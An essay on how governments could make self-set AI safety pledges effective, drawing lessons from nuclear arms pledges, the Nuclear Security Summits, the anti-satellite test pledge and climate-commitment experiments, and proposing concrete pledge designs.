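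NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, says the pledges took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service, the deepest nuclear reductions to date. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, put the total reduction at 25,000 or more. By comparison, negotiators had spent about nine years on the START treaty, which the two presidents signed that July.

The pledges included no inspections or exchange of data on starting numbers, so the two sides soon disagreed about what they had promised. Both had pledged to move some warheads to "central storage". The Americans took this to mean storage far from the bases where troops could use the weapons, while the Russians took it to mean any site run by a particular department of their defense ministry, even one at a naval base.

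Russia later announced that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 percent. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* gives estimates of the 1991 Soviet stockpile that range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, so a 75 percent cut could leave anywhere from 3,000 to more than 5,400 weapons. An AI pledge to raise testing by half would be just as ambiguous if the government never published how much testing it did before.

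Much of this would probably have happened without any pledges. The Cold War was ending, both governments wanted to save money, and Germany and South Korea were growing less keen to host American weapons. Both governments also feared that the Soviet Union would lose control of its arsenal as it fell apart. A group in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize nuclear weapons, and the Soviet military had begun pulling tactical weapons out of most of the republics. The pledges most plausibly affected the speed and scale of the cuts, because Bush's announcement gave Gorbachev something specific to match while both could still act.

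The restraint lasted much longer than the goodwill. The United States finished carrying out its pledges in 2003, five years late. Russia declared in 2004 that it was no longer bound by its pledges, but Sokov and Potter think it kept carrying them out and finished two or three years later. In 2018 Russia called them "fully relevant". American assessments of Russia's record have varied. A 2020 report quoted by The Washington Times (2020) found that Russia no longer felt bound by its promise on warheads for ground forces, while a later one found it in compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Russia has more recently deployed tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, which had promised in 1991 to send its Soviet weapons back to Russia and did so, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But the American arsenal has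 stayed small, at an estimated 230 or so tactical weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*.

While Gorbachev was making these promises, the Soviet Union was breaking a binding treaty. It had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the program. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, conclude from this and other cases that AI agreements will probably need effective verification. The contrast with 1991 suggests a narrower lesson, that without inspections the Soviet Union followed its interests whether or not its promises were legally binding. Its leaders wanted to be rid of warheads they might lose, and they apparently thought secret biological weapons gave them an advantage.

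American presidents tried the same approach twice more. In 2001, George W. Bush offered to cut the US nuclear arsenal by two thirds without a formal agreement, but Vladimir Putin wanted a treaty, and the two agreed on a very short one. In 2013, Barack Obama proposed a joint declaration on cutting warheads by about a third, and Moscow refused to consider it without also discussing missile defense. A rival that wants something in return can decline to respond to a self-set pledge.

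### Promises at the Nuclear Security Summits

Between 2010 and 2016, leaders met at four summits on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Many brought national promises, which diplomats called "house gifts". Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, by the 2012 summit. These pledges were much closer to a round of NDCs than anything governments have done on AI safety, because each country chose its own promise and the next summit, two years later, served as a deadline.

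Michelle Cann, Kelsey Davenport and Margaret Balza found in 2012 that 30 countries had completed about 80 percent of the more than 60 promises they made at the first summit. Governments mostly reported their own progress, and nobody had the job of reviewing them. But removing uranium is easy to confirm, since a country either ships it out or keeps it. Ukraine shipped out its last stock in March 2012, days before the second summit.

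The number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2012 to 24 in 2016. The pledges explain only part of this drop. The United States had been collecting weapons-usable uranium from abroad for years and often paid for its removal. Romania and Libya gave up their last stocks in 2009, before the first summit. Ukraine also received an American-funded research facility. The summits probably gave plans without firm dates a deadline that leaders would be embarrassed to miss.

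Rivalry between countries limited what the pledges achieved. The pledges mostly covered civilian material, while more than 80 percent of weapons-usable material was in military stocks. Belarus pledged in December 2010 to give up its uranium before the next summit, but suspended the removals in 2011 after the United States imposed sanctions. Russia did not attend the 2016 summit, which was the last. Uranium that had left a country didn't return, but governments no longer had a summit deadline to make them act quickly.

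AI safety could use the same format, and funding might help here too if richer countries paid for testing equipment or staff in poorer ones. The closest equivalent to removing uranium would be a step that is hard to undo and easy to confirm, such as opening a testing institute. A dangerous model is much harder to remove from a country than uranium, because its owner can keep a copy.

### The pledge on anti-satellite missiles

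On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. Canada made the same pledge within weeks of the American announcement. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on others to do the same, and nine voted against it, including Russia and China. By late 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge.

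The pledge worked very well as a focal point because it covered one specific act and governments could adopt it in nearly the same words. Compliance is also easy to check, since several countries and private companies track objects in orbit and would notice the debris. But only four countries had ever carried out such a test, and the other three, Russia, China and India, did not join. Most of the countries that copied the pledge had no missile to test. The United States gave up very little, since it had last destroyed a satellite in 2008 and depended on satellites more than any other country.

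There is no public record of a destructive test in the three years after the pledge. This is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because 11 years had passed without one between the American test of 2008 and the Indian test of 2019. The pledge may still make the next test more embarrassing, and it could bind a later American government that would otherwise want to test. On the evidence so far, though, it is mostly a shallow commitment that many countries share.

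An AI pledge could take the same form if it ruled out something equally visible, such as publishing the weights of a model that can give expert help with biological weapons. Outsiders would see the publication, and governments without a leading developer could sign without giving anything up. The pledge would matter much more if China signed, since Chinese companies make the strongest models with published weights. This approach would not work for training a dangerous model in secret, because outsiders would have no visible evidence of it.

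### What security agencies can offer

Security agencies can do some things that civilian regulators can't. An ordinary regulator may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerous, because the correct answer is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American arsenal, began testing Claude for such knowledge in 2024. It then worked with Anthropic on a tool to detect dangerous nuclear conversations, which Anthropic offered to share with other developers. The agency could keep its secrets and still help spread a safeguard, so classification doesn't have to stop all learning. (Governments could also put sensitive details of a pledge in a confidential annex.)

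Agencies also have authority. In the autumn of 2026, the task force that works under the director of national intelligence got six AI companies to provide dates. A company that sells to the government has good reason to respond to its requests.

Security officials sometimes want fewer weapons. In 1991, according to Sokov and Potter, the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed to eliminate all tactical nuclear weapons at sea, and civilians at the Pentagon insisted on keeping some of them in storage. Small teams in Washington and Moscow worked out the pledges, and the State Department heard about the American plan only at the last moment. Involving fewer people probably made the decision faster. The Joint Chiefs could also recommend giving up these weapons without anyone accusing them of being naive about the Soviet Union.

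A shared fear can change the payoffs of the game as well as speed things up. Suppose a state that releases an untested model while its rival waits suffers an expected harm of 5, perhaps because criminals could use the model or its developer could lose control of it. Assume that the original payoff of 1 when both release already includes the harm. With k = 0, A now does best by doing whatever B does, and it will wait if it thinks B is more than 20 percent likely to wait. A pledge from B could now change what A does, whereas in the original game it made no difference.

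Rivalry raises how confident A must be that B will wait before A will wait too. At k = 0.5, A will wait only if it thinks B is more than 60 percent likely to do so, and at k = 1, A has no reason to wait even if it is certain that B will. Fear of the rival therefore weakens the incentive to wait that fear of the technology creates, and secrecy makes it harder for A to reach the 60 percent confidence it needs at k = 0.5.

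Both fears were visible in the same week of September 2026. Concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Brockdorff's *Symbolism over Substance* (2026) notes that their previous summit, in May, had left significant omissions and ambiguity on AI. That week, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Chinese officials confirmed that the governments had held a dialogue on AI, and Xi said at the White House that AI should always stay under human control.

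Notification is a sensible place to start, because a warning about an escaped model can help both countries, and the government sending it can withhold details that would expose its own systems. But notification does little to restrain either side. According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers reach a similar understanding.

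Some steps don't have to wait for that. In 1991, each government had reasons to get rid of weapons it might lose even if the other did nothing, so neither needed much confidence in its rival. Protecting model weights from theft similarly makes a country safer whether or not its rival does the same. The United States and China could each pledge to do this now, although the pledges might have little effect on companies that already guard their weights well. A pledge to pause training is more like the ban on biological weapons, because a government that secretly kept training could hope to gain a decisive lead.

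## Pledge designs that could strengthen the mechanisms

Governments can easily promise to protect model weights, but a promise to pause training is very hard to make. Most of what they could usefully pledge lies between these in difficulty, and there the form of a pledge may determine whether it has any effect. The table lists eight designs, the weakness each should fix, and whether the support for it comes from evidence or reasoning. No government appears to have tried any of them in a self-set AI safety pledge, so all the evidence comes from other fields, laboratories or companies.

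| Design | Weak link | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small common core, the rest self-set | Focal points: every pledge uses different terms | Laboratory evidence for common commitments, reasoning for the mixture |
| Pledges about a government's own acts | Mobilization: nobody can tell who failed | The nuclear summits, otherwise reasoning |
| Conditional pledges | Focal points: governments fear acting alone | Theory and survey experiments, with mixed results |
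| Short cycles and early revision | Ratcheting: technology outruns the pledge | Laboratory evidence for short cycles, reasoning for early revision |
| Outside review with guaranteed access | Learning: officials see only what companies disclose | One company's experience, otherwise reasoning |
| Named minister, legislature, domestic groups | Mobilization: few people notice a broken pledge | Reasoning |
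| Confidential annex, public summary | Learning: governments classify what they find | Reasoning |
| Penalties or deposits | All four: breaking a pledge costs little | Laboratory evidence, mostly unfavorable to penalties |

### A small common core

Every pledge would include a core worded the same for all governments, such as a format for test results, a definition of a serious incident and a date for the next pledges. Each government would choose the rest of its pledge. In Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, a common minimum did better than individual commitments even when nobody enforced it. But the participants promised amounts of money, and they did not add promises of their own to a common minimum.

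The Paris Declaration, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, already sets out part of a core. Its signatories agree to create a public repository for their evaluations, which could include testing protocols and stress-test results. They also see value in a shared way of classifying incidents, but they set no date for either.

Agreeing on a core takes time, and the least willing government can weaken it. That danger is greatest when the core sets a level of effort and smaller when it covers only definitions, formats and dates. A willing group can also start without the others. A common format could lock in poor tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that small changes to a test's prompts can significantly change a model's score. Each report should therefore describe the method fully enough for another institute to repeat the test.

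### Acts a government controls

A government can pledge actions it controls, such as hiring staff, forwarding incident reports and introducing a bill by a certain date. It can't guarantee that the legislature will pass the bill or that criminals will never misuse a model. If it fails to take a pledged action, it can't blame a developer, and a journalist with no technical training can see that it failed. Governments at the Nuclear Security Summits kept many promises of this kind, and Tørstad and Wiborg's model suggests that a cautious government will promise more when it is surer of what it can deliver.

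A government could keep such a pledge and still achieve nothing, for instance by hiring forty testers without giving them any models to test. It should therefore pair each input with an output it also controls, such as a number of published test reports. Even then, the reports would not prove that the models were safe. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify safety, so nobody could check whether a government had kept a promise to "ensure" it.

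### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge suits a government that would act only if others did too. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) studied a simple form in which each participant offers to contribute if at least k participants contribute in total.

Suppose nine governments are considering joint tests of AI models. Taking part costs a government 10, and each participant's work is worth 3 to every one of the nine. A government that tests alone loses 7. If four take part, each gains 12 and pays 10, so a government cannot lose by offering to join "if at least four of us do". Reischmann and Oechssler call such offers unexploitable. They proved that if participants make only unexploitable offers and keep revising them to do better, they can settle only on outcomes where nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

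A higher k reduces free-riding but makes the project more likely to fail. When four governments take part, the other five each get 12 without contributing. Requiring all nine prevents this, because the project ends if any government stays out, but then a budget crisis in one country can end it too. Even with only five governments, each with an independent 90 percent chance of delivering, all five deliver just 59 percent of the time, while at least four deliver 92 percent of the time.

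In Reischmann and Oechssler's mechanism, offers take effect automatically once enough people have made them. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) proposes a similar arrangement for climate policy, inspired by the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states agree to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national vote once enough states have joined. An AI pledge would not bind governments automatically, so a government that had lost interest could always claim that the others had not fully met its condition.

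Conditional climate pledges are common, but most may be too vague to matter. *Improving International Climate Policy* says that very few nationally determined contributions (NDCs) use conditions. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) counts more than 120 countries whose commitments explicitly depend on money or other countries' policies. These findings may differ partly because some pledges depend on foreign aid, which is different from offering to match another country's effort.

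Aklin and colleagues also tested how the public reacts to such pledges. In October 2021, they surveyed more than 10,000 people in ten high-emitting countries, including the United States, China, India and Britain. Respondents read that countries needed to cut emissions by 30 percent on average by 2030 and said how much their own country should promise. Later they read about a pledge supposedly made by another country. Someone who had answered 40 percent might read that the other country had pledged 50 percent outright, or 40 percent plus another 10 if other countries did the same.

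A foreign pledge made respondents want slightly more from their own country only when it was unconditional and above their own figure. When a foreign pledge matched their figure, making the last 10 points conditional lowered what they wanted from their own country, compared with an unconditional pledge of the same size. Whether respondents thought the other country was similar to their own made no consistent difference.

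Conditions were more useful at home. When respondents chose between pledges for their own country, making the last 10 points conditional raised support by about 5 percentage points if the total pledge was high, but reduced support if it was low. Aklin and colleagues suggest that people will do what seems necessary regardless of what others do, but start to care about fairness when asked for more.

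The foreign result is discouraging for AI pledges, but it comes from ordinary citizens. Officials would probably decide whether to match a technical pledge on reporting or testing, and Aklin and colleagues accept that conditional offers might still influence specialists and interest groups. The domestic result may not carry over well either, because respondents had a scientific benchmark of 30 percent and AI safety has no such benchmark. The safest design is probably a solid unconditional pledge with a small conditional addition that takes effect if a stated number of governments take a countable action by a stated date.

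### Short cycles and early revision

Yearly pledges would become less outdated than five-year ones, and they would limit how much a government risks at one time. In the experiment where more frequent decisions nearly doubled contributions, Gallier and colleagues also measured how far each participant's contribution was from the average of the others. The middle half of these gaps spanned 35 units when participants made one decision per round and about 6 units when they made five, so generous people had much less reason to feel exploited.

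Some writers want even faster revision for AI rules. One draft treaty reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would have governments meet at least once a year to revise a compute threshold, and two researchers think such thresholds may need revision every couple of months. No ministry could write, carry out and review a whole pledge in two months or so. A yearly cycle, with an early revision when a dangerous capability appears, would be more realistic.

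It is hard to tell when a dangerous ability has appeared. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test for such an ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. A pass should therefore lead to a meeting and a revised pledge rather than an automatic ban.

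Governments could also require several institutes to agree. If each of five institutes has a 20 percent chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent, but the chance that three or more do is only 6 percent. These figures assume that the institutes' errors are independent, but institutes that share a flawed test will tend to be wrong together.

### How to relax a pledge without abandoning it

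Governments sometimes need to weaken a pledge, and a rule against doing so could make their first pledges more cautious. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke considers the related problem of how states could relax a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model. Finke examined earlier agreements on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, the ozone layer and the climate. None set criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly dealt with states that wanted to leave before then.

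Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the cap by whether they track the danger, whether states can verify them, how much freedom they leave states, and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies can prepare to race ahead on that day. An absence of AI incidents is also fairly easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident. Progress in safety research and in society's defenses would track the danger best, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough.

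Finke therefore recommends a cap that lasts five years while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties can't agree on those conditions in time, they can extend the cap by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is short because the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, and members would not want to remain bound while an outsider caught up.

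A self-set pledge could borrow parts of this. A government could lower one of its pledged numbers after giving four months' notice and a written explanation. The notice period would give the legislature time to question the minister. The government would have to keep reporting against both the old and new numbers, and the lower number would expire after a year unless renewed. This adaptation rests on reasoning rather than evidence, as does Finke's proposal, although the withdrawal clauses have many precedents. A government might abuse the procedure, but its supporters would at least learn about the change before it happened and could dispute the stated reason.

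### Reviewers with guaranteed access

Reviewers of a testing pledge need the ministry's files and, ideally, the models. The government can open its own files, but it can't promise access to foreign companies' models. In June 2026, the United States restricted foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). At the G7 summit that month, European leaders asked Washington to share access to the latest models (The National, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*). The European Commission has since published an action plan that aims to create structured ways of getting secure access, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

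A government could guarantee that, within 30 days, reviewers will see every relevant file and a list of the government's requests for access to models, with the replies. If a developer or a foreign government refused access, the reviewers would record the refusal. Several governments could also negotiate access together, so that a developer could not easily cut off one institute for publishing an embarrassing result.

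The best evidence that access helps is still OpenAI's decision to monitor more of its training after outside researchers found gaps. Access also creates a security risk, since every additional reviewer could leak something. The ministry could reasonably let reviewers read the most sensitive files only on its premises.

Someone also has to want the review's results. In May 2026, the G7 countries updated the Hiroshima reporting framework for companies, but their leaders did not mention it in the texts they adopted at the summit, according to Brookings. Governments could keep leaders from overlooking the review by putting it on the agenda of a meeting they already attend, such as the 2027 G20 summit under Britain's presidency.

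### People with the right to ask

The White House agreement got its deadlines because a task force was assigned to follow up on it. A self-set pledge could name a minister who must report to the legislature twice a year and answer written questions from domestic groups. This would help a small constituency, because asking one good question can take less effort than running a campaign.

Suitable occasions for questioning a government about its pledge already exist. Burnham made the call for human control of AI in front of the Liaison Committee, the senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The same committee could ask about a pledge's numbers every year. By contrast, the French safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s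 Paris Call* (2026), but CeSIA had no formal role, so no minister had to respond.

Tingley and Tomz found that criticism can reduce approval of a government that falls short, but nobody seems to have tested whether giving campaigners a formal role makes such criticism more frequent or effective. A government may invite only friendly groups to a hearing. Letting any registered group ask questions if it discloses its funding would help with this, and would also show the public which groups depend on AI companies. A government with a secure majority can also sit through an unpleasant hearing without changing its behavior. That problem has no good solution, though opposition members can still publicize a bad answer.

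### A confidential annex

Security agencies may refuse to join a pledge if it could reveal a weapons test or a flaw in a defense system. A confidential annex would let them share details with selected partners, and a public summary would list the number and dates of tests, the models tested and the general type of danger. The nuclear pledges of 1991 might have caused fewer disputes if both sides had privately exchanged starting numbers.

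Officials will be tempted to move embarrassing results into the annex. The Paris Declaration leaves them room to do this, since it promises only "non-sensitive" findings and does not define the term. A pledge could require the government to state in the summary how many results it withheld, let a committee of legislators with security clearance read them, and end the secrecy after two years unless a minister renewed it. These measures would not replace public scrutiny, because a cleared legislator who finds a scandal may not be allowed to describe it.

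### Penalties and deposits

Since nobody enforces self-set pledges, penalties may seem the obvious repair. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, tested penalties and peer evaluation with 371 people in Singapore. Participants played in groups of three and chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units each. Production earned money but raised the risk of a disaster that would wipe out a participant's earnings for the round. With q for a participant's own production and Q for the group's total, expected earnings were

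12q × (1 − (Q/100)²).

Disaster was certain if total production exceeded 100 units. If everyone produces the same amount, the best choice is 19.2 units each, with a 33 percent risk of disaster and expected earnings of 154. But when two participants produce 19.2, the third can expect 194 by producing about 33.5. If each of the three maximizes their own expected earnings, they end up at 25.8 units each, with a 60 percent risk and expected earnings of 124.

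After three ordinary rounds, the groups played 15 more under one of six versions of the rules. In four versions, participants pledged a maximum for the next three rounds, voted on the pledges and then decided individually whether to join the agreement. In two of those four, anyone who joined lost 8 points for each unit above the pledge. In three of the six versions, participants could shift reputation points from one partner to the other after each round, and the researchers arranged for a charity to plant a tree in the winner's name.

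| Version | Average production | Joined | Pledged below their earlier production | Kept the pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pledges | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| No pledges, peer evaluation | 23.2 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges, peer evaluation | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges, penalties | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, penalties, peer evaluation | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

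None of the rules significantly changed production. Penalties raised compliance from 90 to 98 percent, but participants could avoid them by staying out or by pledging what they meant to produce anyway, so higher compliance did not show that the penalties worked.

Peer evaluation didn't help either. Participants gave fewer points to those who produced more, but losing points did not lead people to produce less. In groups without penalties, adding evaluation halved the share of pledges set below earlier production, though this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Unambitious pledges also earned people more points in these groups.

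A planted tree is a much weaker incentive than an election, so the experiment probably understates how much reputation can influence a democratic government. The result on penalties should apply better to governments, because they are just as free to promise little or stay out. Del Ponte and colleagues also review experiments in which participants paid deposits they could lose. Deposits significantly raised contributions in a version where they were high enough to make free-riding unprofitable and the agreement took effect only if everyone joined.

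This suggests attaching any deposit to the common core, whose content a government can't choose for itself. Each member might pay 5 million euros into a joint testing fund and get the money back if it published its report on time. A rich state could easily absorb the loss, and the United States and China might never join. But 5 million euros is a large sum for a small institute, so its director would have a good reason to remind the minister of the deadline.

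### A pledge for a mid-sized country

Imagine a European country of about 15 million people with no leading AI developer. It has 15 technical staff who test models and would have 25 by the end of 2027 without a pledge. On 1 March 2027, it publishes the following pledge, in which all the numbers are illustrative:

1. The government will employ 35 full-time technical staff to test AI models by 31 December 2027.
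2. From 1 July 2027, it will tell partner governments about any serious AI incident within 24 hours of learning of it if lives are in danger, and within 72 hours otherwise. It will publish a summary within 90 days.
3. By 31 March 2028, it will publish tests of at least six newly released frontier models in the common format, with a list of its requests for deeper access and the replies.
4. If at least three other governments make the same offer by 30 September 2027, it will send five of its testers to a joint team from 1 January 2028.
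5. The digital minister will report to parliament every March and September and answer written questions from registered groups within 30 days.
6. Two foreign institutes will review the results in April 2028. They will see all the files, including a confidential annex, and publish their findings.
7. The government will publish its next pledge by 30 June 2028, or within 60 days if three partner institutes agree that a model has crossed a published capability line. It may lower a number after four months' notice with written reasons, but it will keep reporting.

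The first promise could help mobilization because it gives supporters a number and a date. The government could announce 20 new testers, but the pledge would add only 10, because the government would have hired the others anyway. In Melnick and Smith's model, a government under weak pressure and perfect monitoring will meet a pledge of up to about 1.45 times what it would have done without one. Here it would have had 25 testers without a pledge, so the limit is 36, and 35 is about as high as the pledge can usefully go. If it would have had only 20, the limit falls to 29, and it would ignore a pledge of 35. One opposition politician and one newspaper might be enough pressure for this sort of promise, but they probably couldn't win a much larger budget.

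The pledge's reporting deadlines, which use numbers already in American state laws, are its best candidate for a focal point. The fourth promise is for governments that don't want to build a testing team alone. It commits the country to providing five staff it already pays, but only if at least four governments, including its own, take part.

Learning depends on access to models. The institute can buy ordinary access to most released models, but if the United States repeated its June restrictions, the institute might have to fill its quota with models whose weights anyone can download. It would then keep its pledge but learn less about the most capable systems. The reviewers could still compare its methods with those of other institutes and find out which tests missed a known flaw, but they would learn very little about how developers behave inside their own companies.

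The pledge helps ratcheting the least. If developers release 12 frontier models in the first year, six tests cover half of them. If they release 20 the next year and the country promises eight tests, the number rises but the share falls to 40 percent, which repeats the problem of self-defined progression. The second pledge should therefore state both the number of tests and the share of models they cover. Sharing tests may help the government afford a higher number, but the design doesn't require it to promise one.

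The pledge might give the country ten testers, quicker warnings and some results that others can compare. It would not make a foreign developer hold back a dangerous model.

### What the United States would have to change

The United States could promise much more because the main developers are under its jurisdiction. It could start by turning the companies' deadlines under the White House Accord into a pledge about the government's own work. For example, the task force could pledge to report publicly by 31 March 2027 whether each of the six companies had hired an auditor, what the auditor was allowed to examine and whether the board committee had met. The companies could still do the minimum, but the public would see how little they had done.

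A second pledge could commit the United States to giving allied institutes 60 days' notice before new restrictions cut off their access to American models, except in emergencies. The US government would lose some freedom of action, but more testers would look for flaws in systems that Americans also use.

It would be hard to persuade an administration that rejects global control of AI to accept foreign review. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, could do the first reviews instead. Congress could also write the reporting duty into law and fund it, so that the next president could not drop it as easily as an executive order. Making a US pledge conditional on Chinese behavior makes most sense for incident notification, because both countries gain from it. If the United States made domestic testing conditional on Chinese behavior, China would in effect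 decide whether the models Americans use were tested.

### What China would have to change

China has published a good deal about AI safety in general terms. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a global action plan and two versions of a safety governance framework. But according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety framework they promised, and neither had five of the other 17 signatories.

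China could therefore pledge that a named ministry will get each leading developer to publish a framework by a certain date. The ministry has the authority, and anyone could check the result. China could also pledge that developers will publish dangerous-capability tests before they release a model's weights. Outsiders could then download the model and repeat the tests, which would make this pledge easier to verify than most American ones.

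The domestic parts of the design would need to be replaced because a report to China's National People's Congress would bring little independent pressure. Another ministry might provide some, for instance if it had to approve the results. Reviewers could come from a country on good terms with both powers, such as Singapore.

Such pledges might also prepare for stronger commitments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a path from voluntary transparency to verified limits, which the United States and China would first try between themselves. But both governments could just as easily stop at voluntary transparency.

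### A country with almost no AI industry

A country with no AI developers and few experts still buys AI systems, and its hospitals, banks and ministries suffer when those systems fail. Instead of hiring 35 testers, it could pledge to appoint one official who forwards incident reports within 24 hours, and to buy models for public services only from developers that publish safety tests. It could also test how models respond to dangerous requests in its own languages, which foreign institutes may neglect.

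The call published by Finland's president also says that all regions should have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Its signatories include Kenya, Moldova and several other countries without leading AI developers. Such a country may want to make its pledge conditional on foreign help. Aklin and colleagues found that people were generally less willing to send climate aid to a country that made part of its pledge conditional on that aid, unless it also promised a great deal unconditionally. A small country would probably do better to appoint the official first and then ask for money to train a team.

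### When the designs conflict

A precise pledge is easier to review, but it is harder to get governments to sign. Nine governments accepted the Paris Declaration's loose wording on incidents, and some of them might have refused a 72-hour rule. Precision can also lead a government to promise less, because a clear failure is more embarrassing than a vague one. Governments could partly avoid these problems by signing first and adding numbers later, as happened with the White House Accord's deadlines. They would need to give somebody the job of proposing the numbers and set a date for agreeing on them, because otherwise the text may stay vague.

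Conditions reassure a government that it won't have to act alone, but each one also gives it a possible excuse not to act. If a pledge has three independent conditions and each is 70 percent likely to hold, the pledge has only a 34 percent chance of taking effect. Governments should use one condition where they can, and let the pledge take effect unless the reviewers find that the condition has failed. A reluctant government would then have to persuade the reviewers that its partners had not met the condition, instead of just announcing it.

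Frequent pledges leave less time for review. In the draft above, the reviewers must do their work in April and May for the ministry to use their findings in a June pledge. They could check the simple numbers every year and examine the quality of the tests every second year. A large common core limits learning, because governments that all do the same thing can't find out whether something else works better.

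Secrecy may be the hardest conflict to resolve, because security agencies will want the important results in the classified annex. Governments can publish the number of incidents and withhold the technical details, which should be enough for critics to judge a pledge on reporting deadlines. To judge a pledge about models that help build weapons, however, critics would mostly need those details. If the details stay secret, only partner governments and a few cleared legislators could judge whether the government had kept the pledge.
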